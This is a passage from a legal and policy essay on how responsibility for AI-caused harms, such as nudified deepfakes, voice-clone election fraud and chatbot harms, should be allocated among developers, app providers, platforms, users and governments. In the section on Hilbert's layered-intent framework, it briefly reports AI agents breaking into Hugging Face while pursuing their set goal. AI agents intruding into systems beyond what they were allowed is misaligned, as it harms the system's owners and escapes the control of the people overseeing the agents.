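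A defender can reply that the proposal concerns misuse, and a company that automates its call centre isn't misusing anything. This reply excludes unemployment and most environmental damage, but not election fraud. Suppose someone clones the voice of a county election official and phones 200,000 voters to say that their polling stations have moved, and 3,000 of them miss the vote. The official's reputation may suffer a little, and the voters who missed the vote have a grievance. But people who voted as planned have also lost a fair election, and none of the four kinds covers that loss.

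Harm to society could be added as a fifth kind, but it would need a limit, because almost every large harm also hurts society. A workable limit might be the damage that would remain after every identifiable victim had been fully compensated. For example, paying each of the 3,000 voters $100 would not repair the election. Since no individual could claim for such damage, a public authority would have to act, as California is doing with its nuisance claim against OpenAI. For slower damage, such as the concentration of power, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the expert study, suggests competition policy and labour protections alongside technical measures. Those are tasks for governments, which the AI value chain doesn't include.

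### Who controls the point where a harm arises

In the Ghent case, control was spread among several actors. The developer decided what its model could draw, the app provider decided whether the image editor would undress a clothed portrait, the former partner chose the victim, and the social network decided how long the post stayed up.

However, the developer had some control over everything that followed. If its model had been unable to draw a naked body, the editor could not have made the picture without a lot of extra training, and there would have been nothing to post. Saeri and colleagues similarly argue that a safeguard in a model can reduce many of the gravest risks at once, while deployers and users would act too late or on too small a scale.

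Controls applied early, by the developer, cover many uses of a model but also block legitimate ones. A model that can't draw naked bodies can't draw them for a medical textbook either. The developer also doesn't know whether the woman in a photograph has consented, can't delete a post from someone else's network, and loses nearly all control once people have downloaded the weights. For harms that depend on consent or context, companies closer to the user have information that the developer lacks. Context matters much less when someone asks for help making a pathogen more contagious, because very few people have a good reason to ask. The best-placed actor therefore varies with the kind of harm, as the argument requires.

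But the actor to pursue also changes within a single kind of harm. For harm to persons, it may be a pensioner's bank or the provider of a teenager's chatbot, so a lawyer who knew only the heading could not name the actor. The other headings are more informative. For an illegal artifact, the actor is whoever made, holds or shares the file, and for an enabling capability it is, almost by definition, whoever supplies it. For reputational harm, the search starts with whoever made the false statement. For market harm, though, the actor may be the developer that copied the works, or there may be nobody to pursue.

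We could repair the scheme by dividing harm to persons according to how the injury happens, such as through a conversation, a payment or an image. Each heading would then point to fewer actors. But there would soon be a dozen headings, and each new one would bring the scheme closer to studying the facts of each case, as good lawyers already do.

### Control, knowledge and gain

The three factors have different justifications. Whoever controls a danger can reduce it, whoever knows of it is more blameworthy for ignoring it, and whoever profits from an activity should arguably also bear its costs.

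The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the best-known argument about control in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He thought accident law should, within the limits of justice, minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. It should therefore place the loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent the harm whenever prevention costs less than paying for it.

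Suppose people use a photo editor to make 1,000 fake nudes a year, and each does €2,000 of harm, for a total of €2 million. Three companies could each do something about it.

| Company | Measure | Cost per year | Fakes prevented | Harm avoided | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Retrain the model without nudity | €900,000 | 900 | €1.8 million | €900,000 |
| App provider | Check every finished picture | €100,000 | 800 | €1.6 million | €1.5 million |
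| Social network | Screen every upload | €1.2 million | 500 | €1 million | −€200,000 |

The app provider is the cheapest cost avoider, at €125 for each fake it prevents. The developer would spend €1,000 and the network €2,400. This ranking doesn't depend on what a humiliation is worth in euros, which nobody knows. If the provider has to pay for all the harm, it will install the check, because that cuts its total bill from €2 million to €500,000. If the network has to pay instead, it will leave uploads unscreened, because screening costs more than it saves, and the fakes will continue. In theory the network could pay the provider to install the check, but it may not know which app made the pictures.

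The provider need not be the only one to act. After its check, 200 fakes remain, which do €400,000 of harm. Retraining the model for €900,000 would no longer be worthwhile. But if the network could halve that harm by removing reported pictures within an hour, it would prevent €200,000 of harm for €60,000 a year. A rule that assigned responsibility only to the single cheapest avoider would not require the network to do this.

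Assigning responsibility by cost alone can also place it on the victim. A teenager could keep her photographs off the internet for free, so one might call her the cheapest cost avoider and leave her with the loss. Most people would find that outrageous. One member of the expert panel wrote that giving responsibility to those affected "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability". Considering knowledge and gain as well as control helps avoid this result, because she knew of no particular threat and gained nothing from the editor.

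But saying that responsibility should follow control, knowledge and gain doesn't settle which matters most when they conflict. A hobbyist who trains a model to undress people and gives it away knows what it is for, earns nothing, and loses control of it when he uploads it. A cloud company that rents him the chips earns money but may not know what he is doing, and couldn't find out without inspecting its customers' files.

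The best reply is that different forms of responsibility depend on different factors. Control matters most for a duty to prevent harm, knowledge for punishment, and gain for deciding who should help to pay. The hobbyist could then deserve punishment, while the cloud company owes at most a contribution to a compensation fund. This resolves the conflict sensibly, but it relies on what we want from the responsible party rather than on the kind of harm.

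That raises a doubt about the whole argument. If control, knowledge and gain determine who is responsible, we could examine each actor for them directly and skip sorting the harms. A defender can answer that we first have to specify what an actor controlled. In Ghent, all nine contributors had a little influence over "the harm", but only the network controlled whether the post stayed up after the teacher reported it. As Thompson advised about the oil spill, we need a precise description of what went wrong before we can assign responsibility. But "the post stayed up for nine days" is much more precise than "harm to persons", and we can identify who is responsible mostly from that description rather than from the category.

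### Victims with nobody to hold responsible

The claim that every victim will have somebody to hold responsible is false as it stands. The magazines that closed their submission pages suffered a real loss, but a person who sends in a bad story has done nothing unlawful. We can narrow the claim to victims of a wrong, but it still has gaps.

Suppose a dentist in Malmö finds a sexual deepfake video of herself online. The app's provider says the developer's model got past its filter, and the developer says the provider had switched off a safety setting. The network hosting the video removed it within a day of her report, and the user concealed their identity with a stolen account. A judge who considers each company separately might accept all the excuses, or might find both the provider and the developer careless without being able to tell which failure let the video through. Assigning each kind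 of harm to a different actor can make this problem worse, because nobody then has to account for the whole injury.

Joint liability is the usual remedy when several parties are at fault, because it leaves them to argue over their shares among themselves, using logs and contracts the victim has never seen. Hilbert would apply it when several actors' choices produced a harm that nobody can clearly divide among them.

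California's Supreme Court went further in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not tell which hunter had fired it, so the court held each hunter liable unless he could show that he had not caused the injury. The same reasoning could help a victim who knows that a fake came from one of two apps whose makers were both reckless. It would not help if one of the apps had good safeguards, because the court shifted the burden of proof on the ground that both hunters had been careless.

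Joint liability can also be harsh. Suppose a court values the dentist's injury at €40,000 and assigns 70 per cent of the fault to the vanished user, 20 per cent to the app provider and 10 per cent to the developer. Under full joint liability, the provider might pay all €40,000, although its share is €8,000. Many American states have restricted the rule for this reason. One compromise divides the user's share among the parties who can pay, in proportion to their fault. The provider would then owe about €26,700 in total and the developer about €13,300.

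No version of joint liability helps if every company was careful or nobody can find out which software made the picture. Hilbert considers several American models for cases where proof is the problem. Under the law on cleaning up polluted sites, each contributor is liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. Nuclear operators must pay into a common insurance pool. A tax on each vaccine dose finances a fund that pays about 60 per cent of its awards through settlements, without officially concluding that a vaccine was to blame.

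A similar fund for deepfakes might charge image services a tenth of a cent for each picture of a person. If they made five billion such pictures a year, the fund would collect €5 million and could pay 1,000 victims €5,000 each. But careful and careless companies would pay the same rate unless the charge rose with a company's record of misuse, so Hilbert regards such funds as a complement to liability for fault. Joint liability and a fund would together leave far fewer victims without compensation, but neither requires sorting the harms first.

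### Duties by role

The EU's AI Act mostly assigns duties by role. Its supporters can argue that a company needs to know its obligations before it sells anything. The company can't know in advance which harm its product will cause, but it knows whether it is building an AI system or using one. A provider has the design documents and can test the system, while a deployer knows the workplace and the people the system will affect. Each can therefore prepare for the duties it is able to carry out.

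This is an advantage over harm-first allocation, which is easiest to apply after something has gone wrong. A small firm that builds recruitment software can look up a provider's duties today. It would be much less useful to tell the firm that its responsibility will depend on whether someone later suffers an injury or a loss of reputation.

The Act's duties depend on harm as well as role, though. The strictest duties apply only to high-risk uses, so legislators had already thought about possible harms before they wrote the duties for each role. The nudification ban exists because of the harm, and a company's role then determines which test it has to pass.

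Assigning responsibility by role works badly for anyone who has no role under the Act, such as the Ghent user, the bank that transfers a pensioner's savings, or a social network that neither supplies nor uses AI. Other laws apply to all of them, usually because legislators started with a particular harm, such as payment fraud, and looked for whoever could reduce it.

### Stage and intention

Hilbert (*PNAS*, October 2026) begins with how people build machine-learning systems. Someone chooses each system's objective before training begins. In his view, an AI output is therefore "a composite of layered human intents", and the law's task is to trace those intents to the people who had them. He distinguishes five layers, numbered 0 to 4.

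| Layer | Main actors | What they decide | In the Ghent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Investors, developers | What the system should optimise for | The model should produce realistic pictures on request |
| 1. Training and alignment | Developers | Data, architecture and feedback | Training on photographs that included nudes, then fine-tuning on bodies |
| 2. Deployment | Providers, deployers | Audience, instructions and safeguards | An upload button with no check on undressing |
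| 3. User interaction | Users | The request | "Make her nude" |
| 4. Duty of care | Users, operators | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | Whether the shop looked into what customers were ordering |

At each layer, Hilbert asks three questions. The attribution question is whether the conduct was this party's intentional act, and how specific the intention was. The causation question is whether the party's choices contributed to the harm, whether it could have foreseen harm of that type, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For a user, it also includes whether the request dominated the result and whether the user got around reasonable safeguards. The apportionment question is what share the party should bear.

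He explains the grading with dice. Someone who makes a die with the same number on every side knows what it will show, while someone who makes a fair die chooses only the odds. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides, and its developer shaped the odds through training. The developer did not choose any particular harmful sentence, but it is responsible for the odds to the extent that it knew or should have known about the dangerous ones.

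This approach deals well with the break-in at Hugging Face, which fit none of the four kinds of harm. For Hilbert, whoever set the goal of OpenAI's agents is more responsible because the agents found an unexpected way to pursue it. He doesn't have to decide whether the intrusion was an injury to a person or the misuse of a capability.

Intention is less useful for assigning responsibility than Hilbert suggests, however. Every developer of a language model, careful or reckless, intends it to predict text. They differ in how much harm they could foresee and whether they could have chosen a safer design, and a court would ask about both in an ordinary negligence case. A social network that only hosts a finished picture also has no obvious place among the layers, although in Ghent it was the only company that could have taken the post down.

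Hilbert's framework also requires some sorting of harms. He argues that an actor can be liable without intending a specific output if its decisions made that category of output a foreseeable risk. A court therefore has to define the category. Almost everything was foreseeable if the category is "harmful content", but perhaps nothing was if it is "a philosophical conversation that romanticises death". Hilbert sorts the harm at his second question, whereas harm-first allocation sorts it at the start.

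### Developers and governments, whatever the harm

Another view is that we should hold the developers of general-purpose AI and the authorities that regulate them mainly responsible for nearly every harm. The best evidence that experts hold this view is the study by Saeri and colleagues. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

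The panel rated how responsible seven actors were for each risk, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The actors were developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialised AI, deployers, infrastructure providers, users, "affected stakeholders" such as members of the public, and governance actors, meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies. General-purpose developers received a median of 4 or 5 on nearly all 24 risks, and governance actors did on most. Affected stakeholders mostly received 2 or 3, although the panel considered them and users the most vulnerable.

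The experts reasoned largely about where prevention works best. Developers choose a model's design and default settings, which affect everyone further down the chain. But a developer that slows down to improve safety bears the burden of the delay alone and falls behind its competitors, while everyone shares the benefits. Saeri and colleagues conclude that voluntary action isn't enough and that governments have to change the incentives. They warn that responsibility shared among many actors can disappear into what they call an accountability sink, where nobody really holds it.

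Evidence that the other actors' ratings changed with the risk would support harm-first allocation. Saeri and colleagues describe deployers, infrastructure providers and users as moderately to highly responsible "across many risks", which implies that their ratings were lower for some other risks. Individual experts did distinguish between harms. One thought deployers should answer for breaches of privacy, because they decide what data to collect and how long to keep it. Another blamed job losses on the employer that adopts AI, since we don't expect makers of solar panels to look after coal miners. A third blamed users for most toxic content, because they elicit it from the model. These are single opinions, but each assigns responsibility to someone other than the developer on the basis of who has control.

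MIT's *Delphi findings* presents the ratings as a matrix with a row for each risk, so that organisations can find their part in managing it. A reader therefore still starts with a kind of harm and then looks up the actors.

The high scores for developers are also less decisive than they look. An expert could give a 5 to developers, deployers and governments alike, because the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total. "Responsibility" combined an obligation to lead, the ability to help and a causal contribution to the harm, but did not include a duty to pay compensation. One expert rated governance actors as only minimally responsible for fraud, arguing that calling them responsible is like saying that judges are responsible for crimes.

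The study could not have found that banks or social networks were the best-placed actors, because neither was listed separately. Its categories of harm are also broad. "Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation" includes voice-cloning scams, plagiarism by students and humiliating sexual images, and an expert had to give each actor one score for all of them. An expert who thought that app providers should prevent fake nudes and that universities should prevent plagiarism could not record that view.

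### What each approach predicts

Each of the four approaches is meant to describe a sensible way to assign responsibility, so if lawmakers and courts are at all sensible, their decisions should show some of the patterns each approach predicts.

| Approach | Prediction | Where it holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm first | The responsible actors and the required proof change with the kind of harm | EU product liability covers illness but not humiliation alone; possession of CSAM is a crime without proof of injury to an identified person in Britain | Fraud and chatbot suicides share a heading but not a responsible actor; in the Grok cases, the harms all lead to one corporate group |
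| Role | A company's duties depend on its place in the chain | The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems; its separate tests for providers and deployers | The same app provider is liable for one injury and not another |
| Stage and intention | Liability grows as an actor's intention comes closer to the harm | *Grokster* and *Cox*; Britain's ban on models made for CSAM | British banks reimburse fraud victims though they intended nothing |
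| Developers and governments | Developers carry the main duties, and governments enforce them, whatever the harm | Safety laws for the most capable models; copyright duties in training | The 48-hour removal duty falls on platforms; Britain's tool offences mainly target specialised tools |

These results show what legislators were willing to do, which may differ from what was fair. A country might regulate platforms because they are easy to fine, or spare developers because they lobbied well. The failures also vary in importance. Hilbert includes strict liability at the bottom of his scale, so the British banks fit his theory, but a theory that allows for liability both with and without intention predicts less than it appears to. The experts in the Delphi study said who should reduce risks, so a law that makes someone else pay for an injury doesn't contradict them.

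The EU's Product Liability Directive is a good test because liability under it can depend on the kind of harm even when the provider's role stays the same. Suppose a provider sells the same app to two people. One becomes ill because of its advice, and the other is humiliated by its pictures but stays healthy. The provider's role, intentions and place in the chain are the same in both cases, yet only the first customer can claim under the directive. Of the approaches considered, only harm-first allocation predicts that difference.

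The British offence of supplying a CSA image-generator separates the approaches in another way. Two companies might supply models that can produce the same illegal picture, but only the one that made or adapted its model for that purpose commits the offence. The kind of harm is the same in both cases and the companies' roles are roughly the same, so Hilbert's emphasis on intention explains the difference best.

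Companies' disclosures to investors support more than one approach, because they varied with both the kind of harm and the company's role. Tesla may account for some of the difference between roles.

For many of the misuse incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, the records named no provider or deployer, which is a problem for any approach that needs to know who was involved. In those cases, allocation by role has no party to start with, Hilbert's approach has no chain of decisions to trace, and harm-first allocation can only classify the injury. A safety duty that applies to every developer works without that information, because a regulator can enforce it before anyone has made the picture. It would not compensate the victims of those incidents, but it might reduce the number of new ones.
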